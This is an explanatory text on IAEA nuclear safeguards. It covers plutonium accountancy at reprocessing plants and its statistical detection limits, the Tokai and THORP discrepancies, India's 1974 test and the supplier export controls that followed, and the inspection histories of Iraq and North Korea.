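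### From fuel assemblies to powder

A typical reprocessing plant has three material balance areas. The first holds used fuel, which arrives in assemblies that inspectors can identify and count. The IAEA describes such material as being in "item form", a term that also covers material in sealed cans and drums. The material unaccounted for (MUF) in an area that holds only items should be zero. Any other result means that the accounts contain a mistake or an item is missing.

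The plant then chops up the fuel and dissolves it in nitric acid, leaving no separate items to count. Liquids, gases and powders are "bulk" material, so staff have to measure how much there is and what it contains. They do this in an input accountancy tank, the key measurement point between the first area and the second. THORP, a British reprocessing plant at Sellafield, had two of these tanks, each holding 23 cubic metres. According to Nuclear Engineering International, staff filled a tank, stirred it so that a sample would represent the whole, weighed it and emptied it.

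A laboratory measures the concentration of plutonium in the sample. One method is to add a known amount of a plutonium isotope that is rare in used fuel, then measure the ratio of isotopes in the mixture. If the mixture has ten atoms of plutonium from the fuel for each atom of the added isotope, the sample contained about ten times as much plutonium as the chemist added. Multiplying the concentration by the volume of liquid gives the total in the tank. At 2 grams per litre, a full THORP tank would hold 46 kilograms of plutonium, and an error of 1 percent would be nearly half a kilogram.

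In the second area, chemical processing separates the plutonium from the uranium and waste. Operators have to measure everything that leaves, including plutonium lost in liquid waste and in the hulls, the chopped-up metal tubes that held the fuel. Some plutonium also stays in pipes and filters. This "hold-up" is hard to measure, and operators mainly estimate it with models. The third area stores the finished powder. Staff have already weighed, analysed and canned it, so inspectors can go back to counting items.

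Until the fuel dissolves, the only figure for its plutonium is an estimate that the reactor's operator calculated from the fuel's history. Inspectors can also compare this estimate with the measurement in the input tank. The gap between the two is called the shipper/receiver difference, and a large one can mean a bad estimate, a bad measurement or a real loss.

### Checking the operator's figures

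The operator makes these measurements first and records them in a ledger. The national authority sends reports to the IAEA, and inspectors compare the reports with the ledger and the ledger with the material. About once a year, the operator empties as much of the equipment as possible and measures the whole stock, and inspectors come to verify it. They also visit in between.

Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything, so they choose items at random. Suppose a store has 200 cans with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each, and a government wants to divert 8 kilograms by emptying four of them. The IAEA's formula for the number of cans to check is:

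n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

*N* is the number of cans in the store, *D* is the number the government has to empty, and *β* is the risk the agency will accept of missing all the empty cans. Inspectors must check 88 cans to have a 90 percent chance of picking at least one empty one, and 32 to have a 50 percent chance.

A more careful government could take 40 grams from every can instead. Inspectors could then discover the diversion by measuring any can, but only with an instrument that can detect a 2 percent shortfall. Inspectors therefore often combine methods, using a quick radiation test on many cans and sending samples from a few to a laboratory.

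A government can use two main methods to conceal missing material in its accounts. It can leave the stolen plutonium on the books, so that an inspector has to measure the right can to discover the false entry. Or it can keep honest records and let the loss appear as material unaccounted for (MUF), hoping that the IAEA will attribute it to measurement error. Overstating the plutonium in waste would help bring the MUF back towards zero.

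### Seals, cameras and the scale of the system

After measuring a can, inspectors can seal it or the store and point a camera at it. At the next visit, they only need to check that nobody has opened it, instead of measuring it again. This is called containment and surveillance. Some seals have unique markings, and others contain electronics that log every opening and can transmit the record. The IAEA had nearly 1,400 cameras in place in 2025 and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

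Seals and cameras supplement measurement but cannot replace it. If a camera fails or a worker breaks a seal by accident, inspectors have to measure the material to find out whether any is missing. When the IAEA (2014) set out its plans to tailor inspections to each country, it promised that accountancy and its verification in the field would "remain at the core" of safeguards.

The IAEA reported carrying out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 plants and other locations in 2024, and nearly 3,000 activities in 2025. Safeguards agreements cover 191 states, but some receive little scrutiny. States with very little nuclear material can agree to a "small quantities protocol", and the original version suspends both their duty to submit an initial report and the agency's right to inspect. The IAEA has warned that this significantly affects its ability to draw credible conclusions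 about states with that version.

The largest civil stocks of plutonium are in countries where the NPT does not require inspection. According to figures compiled by Japan's Cabinet Office, the United States, Russia, Britain and France together held about 370 tonnes of unirradiated plutonium at the end of 2024. Japan had 8.6 tonnes at home, and China did not report a figure.

### How much, and how soon

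The IAEA's significant quantities, its planning figures for the material needed for one bomb, determine how small a loss inspectors try to detect. The agency also estimates how long a government with everything else ready would need to turn diverted material into metal bomb parts. It sets deadlines for detection, called timeliness goals, with these conversion times in mind. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) lists the deadlines.

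| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days for metal, 1–3 weeks for compounds | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days for metal, 1–3 weeks for compounds | One month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

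The agency still uses these goals. In July 2025 it wrote to Iran that a check of the country's highly enriched uranium was overdue under the one-month goal (IAEA, 2025). The agency can relax the goals for a state if it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear work there and the state has accepted the Additional Protocol, a 1997 agreement that gives inspectors more information and access.

For separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the IAEA's detection goal is longer than the conversion time. A government that diverted plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have the metal parts of a bomb in ten days, but the IAEA would still meet its goal if it took 30 days to detect the diversion. The conversion estimates exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the bomb, so the actual gap is smaller.

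Critics also argue that the quantities are too large. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, for weapons of various sizes. A 20-kiloton bomb, slightly smaller than China's first, would take 6 kilograms of plutonium with low technical skill and 3 with high skill. A 1-kiloton bomb might take only 1 to 3 kilograms. The IAEA's figure includes an allowance for material lost in manufacturing, which explains some of the difference but probably not a factor of two or more. If the agency cut the figure to 4 kilograms, its measurements would have to be twice as accurate to meet the same standard, and at large plants they already fall far short of it.

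### The smallest loss that an annual balance can reveal

Even when nothing is missing, measurement error scatters the MUF around zero. The standard error, σ, measures the width of this scatter. The IAEA needs a threshold above which it treats a MUF as suspicious. If the errors are normally distributed, a threshold of 1.645σ gives a false alarm in 5 percent of balances where nothing is missing.

Now suppose that an amount *L* really is missing. The MUF will scatter around *L* instead of zero. For it to exceed the threshold 95 percent of the time, *L* has to be another 1.645σ above the threshold:

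L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

A plant that wants to detect a loss of 8 kilograms with this reliability therefore needs a standard error below about 2.4 kilograms.

Rokkasho, a large Japanese reprocessing plant, was designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing about 8 tonnes of plutonium. The IAEA's glossary gives 1 percent as the expected uncertainty of a plutonium balance at a reprocessing plant, or 80 kilograms a year at Rokkasho. With that uncertainty, the smallest loss that an annual balance could reliably detect is 263 kilograms, enough for more than 30 bombs. Reliably detecting a loss of 8 kilograms would require an uncertainty of 0.03 percent. If a government diverted 8 kilograms in a year, the balance would raise an alarm about 6 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if it diverted nothing.

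Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this argument in 1990 in *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* His limit for Rokkasho was 246 kilograms, based on a slightly lower throughput. Lyman, who revisited the paper fifteen years later, reports that the IAEA had acknowledged the problem and worked to a looser standard based on what measurements could detect. The agency's revised criteria of 1991 omitted the term for this standard. Lyman notes that some saw the change as an attempt to raise standards, but thinks it could also have been a way to hide an embarrassing number.

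The fifth condition for a countable stock was that misuse shows up in the count. A store of sealed cans meets this condition well, but an annual balance at a plant the size of Rokkasho would show only a very large diversion.

### More frequent balances

If the error is a fixed percentage of the plutonium that passes through, shorter balance periods greatly reduce the error in each balance. The figures below are for a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a 1 percent error.

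| Balance period | Plutonium handled | Standard error | Smallest loss reliably detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg |
| One month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
| One week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg |

In theory, a weekly balance would catch the sudden removal of 8 kilograms, as Miller also found. But more frequent balances produce more false alarms. If each weekly balance had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, an honest plant would have a 93 percent chance of at least one in a year. If the agency cut the weekly rate to 0.1 percent, the smallest detectable loss would rise to about 7 kilograms, still under the limit.

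The closing stock is hard to measure in practice. Lyman points out that clearing out and measuring a large plant takes about a week, so operators can't do it every week. The alternative is near-real-time accountancy, in which the operator estimates the amount in each piece of equipment while the plant keeps running. Suppose the equipment holds 200 kilograms and staff can estimate this to within 2 percent. The opening and closing stocks would each have an error of 4 kilograms. If those errors are independent, the smallest detectable loss over a week rises from 5 kilograms to about 19.

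A government could also remove 8 kilograms over a year, at about 150 grams a week. No single weekly balance would reveal this, so the IAEA adds the balances together and looks for a trend. How much this helps depends on the type of error. Real plants have both random errors, which partly cancel, and errors that go in the same direction every week, such as those from a badly calibrated instrument. If all the errors were random, 52 weekly balances would reveal a total loss of about 37 kilograms. If they all went in the same direction, the limit would be back at 263 kilograms.

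In process monitoring, instruments track the levels, temperatures and flows in tanks and pipes, and inspectors look for movements that do not match declared operations. These data may give only a rough idea of how much plutonium has moved, but a tank that empties at the wrong time is suspicious even if the annual balance shows no loss.

### Dust and waste at Tokai

Tokai, north-east of Tokyo, has a plutonium fuel factory and a small reprocessing plant, and both have had large discrepancies in their plutonium accounts. Soon after the factory opened in 1988, operators noticed that a lot of plutonium powder was sticking inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where staff handle it. Lyman writes that the material unaccounted for (MUF) had grown to about 69 kilograms by 1994.

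The operator, a government-funded corporation called PNC, had developed an instrument with Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, to measure the powder without opening the boxes. Its error was about 15 percent, or 10 kilograms on a stock of 69. So even if all the missing plutonium seemed to be in the boxes, the IAEA could not rule out that someone had taken enough for a bomb. The IAEA asked PNC to cut the boxes open, but PNC resisted. In May 1994, after an American group, the Nuclear Control Institute, made the dispute public, Japanese officials confirmed that the plutonium had collected as dust in 17 glove boxes. "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line," a PNC spokesman said, as quoted in Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). PNC spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and announced in November 1996 that the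 MUF was below 10 kilograms.

The discrepancy at the reprocessing plant was a shipper/receiver difference that had built up since 1977. In January 2003 Japan disclosed that the plant had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium than the incoming fuel was estimated to contain. The IAEA responded that the plant had measured its waste badly in the past. IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei said the agency remained confident that nobody had diverted any material, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*.

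On 1 April the government revised the gap to 59 kilograms. The science ministry blamed a computational error, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). Of the other 147 kilograms, the government said that 106 were in liquid waste, 12 were in hulls and 29 had decayed into americium. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, since plutonium in waste is hard to measure.

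The remaining 59 kilograms, enough for seven bombs, are less than 1 percent of the 6.9 tonnes that the plant had extracted, so measurement error could explain them. The record contains no sign of a theft at either plant, and the recovered dust is good evidence against one at the factory. But both explanations came years after the discrepancies began, at sites where the IAEA aimed to detect a diversion within a month.

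### The leak at THORP

At THORP, about 20 significant quantities of plutonium went missing because of a leak rather than theft. A pipe feeding one of the two accountancy tanks began to crack, possibly in July 2004, and liquid ran onto the floor of a sealed concrete cell. By the time anyone found the leak, it had released 83,000 litres of liquid containing 22 tonnes of uranium and about 160 kilograms of plutonium, according to the regulator's findings in World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*.

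Nuclear Engineering International reconstructs the discovery from the operator's inquiry. The plant normally expected shipper/receiver differences within 0.45 percent. In August 2004 one batch of fuel showed 0.59 percent, which nobody considered significant. On 17 March 2005 the figure for the next batch was 3 percent. An independent check confirmed it, but staff assumed the complicated calculations contained a mistake, and the plant kept running. In mid-April, a recalculation put the difference for the first batch at 3.9 percent, and a third batch showed 9 percent. Managers then ordered a camera inspection, which found the liquid on 20 April.

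Accountancy revealed the leak after the equipment meant to detect leaks had failed. According to the US Department of Energy, a gauge in the cell produced over 100 spurious alarms between July 2004 and March 2005, and operators investigated only two. But the material balance was slow, and people explained away its results because they did not believe a modern plant could leak.

Process data could have exposed the loss sooner. On 15 January 2005, two months before the 3 percent result, the gauge jumped by 8 centimetres and the cell's temperature rose by 3°C. Samples from the cell floor had contained uranium as early as August 2004. Nobody acted on them, and a faxed laboratory result was not entered while a computer link was down.

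Lyman judges the case more harshly. In 2001 the operator and EURATOM, which was responsible for inspecting THORP, had described near-real-time accountancy there as "fully operational". EURATOM also had its own access to process data, yet Lyman found no indication that it noticed the leak any sooner than the operator. The case is stronger evidence about whether people notice discrepancies than about whether measurements can reveal them, since the eventual discrepancies were up to 20 times the normal limit. A government diverting plutonium would presumably take less and try to hide it. Diversion would also be far harder than a leak, because the government would have to get highly radioactive liquid out of a shielded cell.

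### The replies to Miller

When a large MUF causes alarm, officials usually reply that it is a statistical result and may not correspond to any missing plutonium. In February 2005, two months before the leak came to light, an annual audit reported a MUF of 29.6 kilograms at Sellafield. The UK Atomic Energy Authority said that the figure was "within international standards" and that there was no evidence of a real loss (Los Angeles Times, *Plant Can't Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium*). Frank Barnaby, a former British weapons scientist, replied that officials would be unable to prove that nobody had smuggled the plutonium out (Ball 2005, *Plutonium books don't balance at UK plant*). The authority described MUF fairly, but Barnaby was also right, because a balance with a large error cannot distinguish a plant that has lost nothing from one that has lost enough plutonium for a few bombs.

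Another reply is that Miller treated the detection goals as a test that safeguards must pass, whereas the IAEA uses them to plan inspections. The agency also combines accountancy with seals, cameras and monitors, so a government would have to defeat all of them. This is the better answer, and the combination probably makes diversion from a declared plant much riskier than the 263-kilogram figure suggests. But if inspectors find a broken seal or a suspicious camera recording, they have to measure the material again, and in the liquid part of a large plant the measurement may not be precise enough to show whether any is missing.

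Miller named three improvements that could change his conclusion: smaller errors in the chemical process, weekly near-real-time accountancy, and better measurement of waste. Lyman saw little progress on the first, because the IAEA's expected uncertainty for reprocessing was still 1 percent in 2001. The figure was unchanged in the agency's 2022 glossary. This is weak evidence of a lack of progress, because the agency set the figure in the 1970s as a level that plants should be able to achieve, and some may do better. Halving the uncertainty would still leave Rokkasho with an annual detection limit of about 130 kilograms.

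Rokkasho's safeguards were the most advanced of their kind when Lyman wrote, but he found no report claiming that they could meet the detection goals. Members of the team that developed them said the most important factor in their success was "open and full cooperation" between the IAEA, Japan and the operator. The agency shares its on-site laboratory with the operator. Lyman objects that inspectors could not count on such help from a government planning to divert plutonium.

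So far the problem has arisen in only a very few places. In 2005 Rokkasho was the only large commercial reprocessing plant under IAEA safeguards, and Japan's plants separated no plutonium in 2024 or 2025. At most other sites, including ordinary power stations, inspectors deal mainly with fuel assemblies, which they can count.

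## India's 1974 test and the controls on nuclear exports

India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion in a reactor that the IAEA had no right to inspect. It set off the device at 8 a.m. on 18 May 1974, more than 100 metres under the Thar Desert. Two hours later its foreign secretary, Kewal Singh, told the American embassy that this was a "peaceful nuclear explosion", meant to keep India up to date with techniques for mining and earth-moving. Schneider's *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State* records the embassy's reply that the United States did not think anyone could distinguish peaceful explosions from military ones. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), India has since admitted that it was testing a weapon design.

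### The promise at CIRUS

The reactor, CIRUS, was a gift from Canada. In the agreement of 28 April 1956, made before the IAEA existed, India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and the two governments left the fuel supply to be settled later (summarised in *CIRUS Reactor*, 1956). The United States sold India the heavy water, which slows neutrons so that a reactor can run on natural uranium. The contract of March 1960 limited the water to "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes" (quoted in a State Department telegram, 1970).

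By the time Canada and India discussed fuel, Canada had little leverage left. In a confidential letter of February 1960, it offered India up to 100 fuel elements. India's own atomic energy commission would keep the records and audit the fuel once a year. Canada could ask to take part, but the two countries would then write the report together. The audit would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel, although Canada conceded in the letter that nobody could distinguish it from plutonium made in Indian fuel in the same reactor.

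An American official who was shown the letter said it meant that Canada "had no safeguards", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960). Harry Williamson, the Canadian diplomat who had brought it, privately agreed that the terms were bad. He explained that India would otherwise have finished the reactor alone and loaded it with Indian fuel, and that Canada feared for its reputation if the reactor then failed.

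India had not joined the NPT, so comprehensive safeguards did not apply, and no item-specific agreement covered CIRUS. India therefore did not have to deceive an inspector. The only remaining constraints were two promises of peaceful use that did not mention explosions.

The American and Canadian governments had tried to settle what "peaceful" meant. In November 1970 the United States told India in writing that it would not regard an explosive made with CIRUS plutonium as peaceful, whatever its purpose. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, gave a similar warning. On the day of the test, Schneider (1974) acknowledged in *Indian Nuclear Explosion* that India had not accepted the American reading. India's position was not absurd, because the NPT itself promised countries the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions.

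IAEA inspection would not by itself have removed the ambiguity. In 1971 the Board approved an IAEA agreement with Canada and India for a power reactor in Rajasthan, which used the same phrase, "only for peaceful purposes". Inspectors could have reported that plutonium had left the reactor, and India could have replied that it was going into a peaceful explosive. Inspectors might also have missed the plutonium's removal. Schneider's cable cites a Canadian opinion of 1972 that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses.

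Suppliers closed the gap in the wording with later item-specific agreements, which explicitly ruled out any nuclear explosive device as well as military use. The argument lasted longest in Latin America, where a 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons had left it unclear whether peaceful explosions were allowed. Argentina and Brazil maintained until the late 1980s that they were.

### The trigger list

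Article III of the NPT restricts exports of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or using fissile material, but does not define this equipment. In 1971, 15 supplier states began meeting in Vienna under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, to agree on a definition. A shared definition would keep exporters from winning orders by interpreting the article more loosely than their rivals.

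The Zangger Committee (2026) dates its agreement to 1972. Members would sell a listed item to a non-nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty only if the buyer accepted IAEA safeguards, kept the resulting material out of nuclear explosives, and passed the item on only under safeguards. The list became known as the trigger list because a sale triggered these conditions. Eight governments sent the list to the IAEA in August 1974, three months after India's test.

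The list had two large gaps. France had refused to sign the NPT and did not take part, so it could undercut the suppliers that did. The list also covered objects but not knowledge, so a company could still sell the design of a reprocessing plant.

### The London meetings

Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, had little interest in the NPT before the test. In June 1974 he admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards on the heavy water had been "lousy", according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). That August he decided to bring the main suppliers together, partly so that the United States would not have to go "charging around the world, like Don Quixote". He invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany.

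France was reluctant to join because its officials feared becoming part of a "cartel" of nuclear haves. Without France, West Germany and probably Japan would have stayed away. Kissinger won the French over by promising that the group would decide by consensus, meet in confidence and leave existing contracts alone. The seven governments first met in London in April 1975 and agreed on their guidelines that November. The group was known at first as the London Club and later became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

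The guidelines appear in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978), usually known as INFCIRC/254. Suppliers would require buyers to promise formally not to use the exports for "any nuclear explosive device", and to accept IAEA safeguards on them. The list included sales of heavy water containing more than 200 kilograms of deuterium (about a tonne of heavy water) to any one country in a year, so a sale like the one for CIRUS would now have required inspections. Suppliers would also "exercise restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, and a buyer could not enrich uranium above 20 percent in a supplied plant without the seller's consent.

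Canada proposed selling only to countries that accepted comprehensive safeguards. France called this "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations" and refused. Kissinger privately sympathised with Canada's aim but would not risk losing France. The guidelines therefore required only item-specific safeguards from buyers outside the NPT, as under INFCIRC/66.

### Canada's break and the American law

Canada stopped supplying India with reactor fuel and equipment after the test. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) notes that this hurt India's civil programme, but that the Soviet Union filled the gap. The Soviet Union sold only under safeguards. Still, one supplier acting alone could do little more than shift the business to another. Canada has since resumed nuclear trade with India, and The Tribune reports a uranium deal between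 them worth $2.6 billion.

The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 went further than the London guidelines by making comprehensive safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. It also required the US government to try to renegotiate almost all its existing cooperation agreements. Yugoslavia, which was buying an American power reactor through the IAEA, sent a delegation of ministers and ambassadors to Vienna to protest. The IAEA was the supplier on paper but had no control over the goods. Its director general, Sigvard Eklund, raised the matter with the US vice-president, Walter Mondale, who could not change the law.

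### South Korea, Pakistan and Brazil

While France and West Germany were negotiating the guidelines, they were also selling the kinds of plants that the guidelines singled out. France had agreed to supply reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. West Germany's deal with Brazil covered eight power reactors, reprocessing technology and an enrichment process that separated isotopes by forcing uranium gas through curved jets. Neither Brazil nor Pakistan belonged to the NPT.

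South Korea cancelled its contract under heavy American pressure. France also told Pakistan in March 1977 that it was backing out of their contract, but it had already handed over blueprints. The French government had to compensate the companies that lost the work. West Germany and Brazil refused to cancel, but their deal largely failed on its own. The enrichment process proved uneconomic, Brazil never used the reprocessing technology, and work on the first of the eight reactors took more than twenty years.

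The IAEA wrote new safeguards agreements for all three sales, and for the first time tried to cover technology as well as objects. A buyer that copied an imported plant would have to put the copy under safeguards. Because copying is hard to prove, the suppliers wrote a presumption into INFCIRC/254. For at least 20 years after the original plant started up, any new plant using the same type of process would count as a copy. If Brazil had opened an imported jet plant in 1980, every jet plant it started before 2000 would have needed safeguards, even one that Brazilian engineers had designed from scratch.

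This was an ingenious way round the problem that nobody can count knowledge, but it relied on the buyer to report the new plant or on the seller to hear of it. It also applied only to plants using the same process, so a centrifuge plant did not count as a copy of a jet plant. Yet both use uranium hexafluoride, a highly corrosive gas, and engineers who learn to handle it in one can use the skill in the other. Brazil reportedly used this skill in a separate centrifuge programme without safeguards, before it gave up its plans for nuclear weapons. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland told the IAEA in January 1978 that they did not yet have the laws to carry out the technology rules in full.

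Pakistan's purchases exposed a different weakness, because the trigger list did not cover dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses. By the time France cancelled the reprocessing plant, Pakistan was pursuing enrichment, with centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had obtained from URENCO, a European enrichment company. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, describes how Pakistan's buyers concentrated on dual-use goods such as the inverter, which controls the electricity supply to a motor. Both lifts and centrifuges use inverters, but centrifuges need unusually high frequencies.

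Britain knew by 1976 that Pakistan might be buying inverters for enrichment. But the suppliers' group did not meet between September 1977 and 1991, so British officials had to approach other governments one at a time. They were still arguing in October 1978 about whether to control inverters at all, and Pakistan had working centrifuges that year. Meetings alone might not have stopped Pakistan, since Britain could name at least a dozen countries that made inverters or could have made them, and a part with so many possible suppliers is hard to control.

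### Why refusing and counting need each other

A supplier has the most power over a buyer before delivery. Canada could have withheld the CIRUS reactor in 1956, but by 1974 it could only stop helping India, which already had the reactor, the plutonium and the skills to make its own fuel. Inspection, however, begins when the material arrives and can continue for decades.

Accurate accounting would not stop a country from using separated plutonium in a bomb. The country could lawfully build a reprocessing plant under safeguards, collect plutonium with every gram accounted for, then leave the NPT and turn the plutonium into bomb parts within weeks. This is the best argument for withholding enrichment and reprocessing plants even from buyers that accept inspectors.

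The trigger list combined export controls with material accountancy by making inspection a condition of supply. India could reject the NPT, but if it wanted foreign reactors, it would have to accept inspection of them. The arrangement was only as effective as the suppliers' control of the market. In January 1976 George Vest, the American official who had negotiated the guidelines, told Kissinger that they closed many loopholes but could not prevent "indigenous" development.

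### The charge of a cartel

According to a column in The Statesman, India's government maintained that it had not broken any agreement with Canada, or any treaty, since it had never joined the NPT. It considered the NPT discriminatory. Many developing countries objected to the suppliers' group for similar reasons, because a few industrial states had met in secret to decide what everyone else could buy, even though Article IV of the NPT promised shared technology. The guidelines also applied only to exports to non-nuclear-weapon states.

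Most of the suppliers wrote, in the letters they sent to the IAEA with the guidelines, that they recognised the world's need for nuclear power. They wanted to remove safeguards "from the field of commercial competition", so that a seller could not win a contract by demanding weaker ones. They had decided in 1977 to publish the guidelines partly to dispel talk of a "secret cartel". Italy added that nothing in the guidelines could limit its obligations under Article IV.

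Calling the group a "cartel" was fair as a complaint about who made the rules. Stewart found that Britain's aims in 1975 included protecting its status as a nuclear-weapon state and sparing its nuclear industry unnecessary burdens. The group discussed admitting customer countries, which could have included India and Pakistan, but made no decision. The word does not fit well as an accusation of profiteering, because cartels restrict sales to raise prices, whereas France gave up a contract and paid for doing so.

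### How much the test changed

India's test had little influence on the trigger list, which the Zangger Committee had agreed on two years earlier. The list's conditions already excluded "other nuclear explosive devices", as did the NPT. The idea for the London meetings also predated the test. The National Security Archive's documents include an American committee's proposal for talks with other suppliers dated 25 March 1974, nearly eight weeks before the explosion, although Stewart traces the idea to a discussion between Kissinger and his staff on 31 July. Officials were already worried about France's absence from the Zangger Committee, and negotiations to sell reactors to Egypt, Israel and Iran had begun.

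The test got Kissinger's attention, and he was the person who could bring in France. It was also the first case of civil aid leading to a nuclear explosion that governments could cite when arguing for safeguards. The political scientist O'Mahoney (2020) argues that the test galvanised the NPT's supporters and helps explain why Italy, Japan and South Korea ratified the treaty within about two years. This can be only part of the explanation for Italy and Japan, because both had been waiting for acceptable inspection terms.

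The group did not make comprehensive safeguards a condition of supply until 1992, though of all its changes this one would have mattered most for India's uninspected plants. By then France had decided to join the NPT, and inspectors had uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from the rule.

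## Iraq, North Korea and Iran: what the count misses

Iraq, unlike India, had promised to show inspectors all its nuclear material. It ratified the NPT in 1969, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect in 1972. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in its recorded locations. During the 1980s, Iraqi scientists were also trying to build a bomb, and they did some of that work at Tuwaitha.

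### The other buildings at Tuwaitha

Iraq's declared stock was largely research reactor fuel from France and the Soviet Union. Some of it was highly enriched uranium, so inspectors checked it about twice a year. They visited a few of the dozens of buildings on the site.

Elsewhere on the site, engineers were enriching uranium with calutrons. A calutron gives uranium atoms an electric charge and sends them through a magnetic field, where the lighter uranium-235 follows a slightly tighter curve and lands in a separate collector. The United States had used the method for the Hiroshima bomb and then dropped it as inefficient, and few Western analysts expected anyone to revive it. Iraq was also developing centrifuges and installing more calutrons at an undeclared plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad.

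The inspection rules made this easier to hide. Under the access limits agreed in 1971, inspectors on routine visits could go only to strategic points, and a building with no declared material had none. An inspector counting fuel at the reactor had no right to enter the laboratory next door. The agency could have asked for a special inspection, but it needed grounds for suspicion, and Iraq had supplied nearly everything the agency knew about the Iraqi programme.

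A country did not have to report a new plant until shortly before using it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran, quotes the original deadline for design information as "normally not later than 180 days" before nuclear material first arrived. Iraq could therefore spend years building an enrichment plant without breaking this rule. The exemption for mines and ore processing also let it extract its own uranium with little scrutiny.

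Iraq did break its agreement when it purified and enriched this uranium in secret. But inspectors could not have discovered that from the accounts, because a material balance only shows whether recorded material is missing, and this uranium was never recorded. The balances at Tuwaitha could all be correct even while the calutrons were running nearby.

Inspectors found the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in early 1991. The ceasefire terms let them go anywhere, and the United States gave them intelligence on where to look. In June a team photographed trucks carrying away calutron parts while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, and in July Iraq admitted to the enrichment work. No country has accepted such powers voluntarily in peacetime, so this success is a poor guide to what ordinary inspectors could achieve.

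Iraq also came close to misusing the declared fuel. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract enough highly enriched uranium from that fuel for one bomb, which it hoped to finish by April 1991. Inspectors visited in November 1990 and correctly reported that all the fuel was in place. The bombing that began in January 1991 ended the project. The IAEA learned of the project only in 1995, after the official in charge of Iraq's weapons programmes defected. Inspectors visited about every six months, so Iraq might have had its bomb before anyone counted the fuel again, though its engineers probably could not have kept to the schedule.

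### Ninety grams of plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. Its first report listed about 90 grams of separated plutonium, roughly 1 percent of a significant quantity. North Korea said it had separated this plutonium in a single experiment in 1990, using damaged fuel from its small reactor at Yongbyon.

Inspectors found the plutonium that North Korea had declared. But they also wiped surfaces inside the reprocessing plant and took samples of waste, which laboratories analysed to check North Korea's account. One test measured americium-241, which forms as plutonium-241 decays. Reprocessing removes americium, so freshly separated plutonium contains almost none. About 5 percent of the plutonium-241 decays within one year and more than 13 percent within three, so the ratio of the two isotopes gives the date of separation.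 The samples indicated separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, although North Korea had declared only one. The mix of plutonium isotopes in the waste also did not match the declared plutonium, so North Korea had apparently reprocessed fuel that it had not declared.

The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing from the declaration, because a smear from a glove box looks the same whether the plant has separated a few grams or several kilograms. The waste was more useful, because its volume and composition would indicate how much fuel the plant had processed. American satellite photographs showed two sites at Yongbyon that seemed to hold waste, and North Korea had tried to disguise one of them with earth and trees.

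In February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both sites. The agency had never demanded one against a government's wishes. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme. The United States showed its photographs to the Board in a closed session, and the Board gave North Korea a month to comply. In March North Korea announced it would leave the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council on 1 April. In May the Council called on the country to reconsider but imposed no penalty. China, which could have vetoed anything stronger, abstained.

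Fischer calls North Korea the second country found violating its NPT safeguards agreement, and notes that the case tested some of the measures introduced after Iraq. Detection succeeded, since inspectors noticed the discrepancy within months of their first visit, but governments then failed to get the inspectors into the two sites.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993. The next spring it unloaded the reactor without letting inspectors set aside the fuel rods they wanted to measure. Rods in place since the reactor started up in 1986 would contain more radioactive waste products than later replacements, so measuring selected rods could have shown whether North Korea had secretly removed an earlier load. Workers mixed up the rods, which destroyed that evidence.

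In October 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plants at Yongbyon in exchange for two power reactors and supplies of fuel oil. Inspectors monitored the freeze, but the agreement put off the dispute over the waste for years, and the inspectors never got to see the waste. The freeze stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, which the Security Council did not manage to do. The agreement collapsed at the end of 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and left the treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

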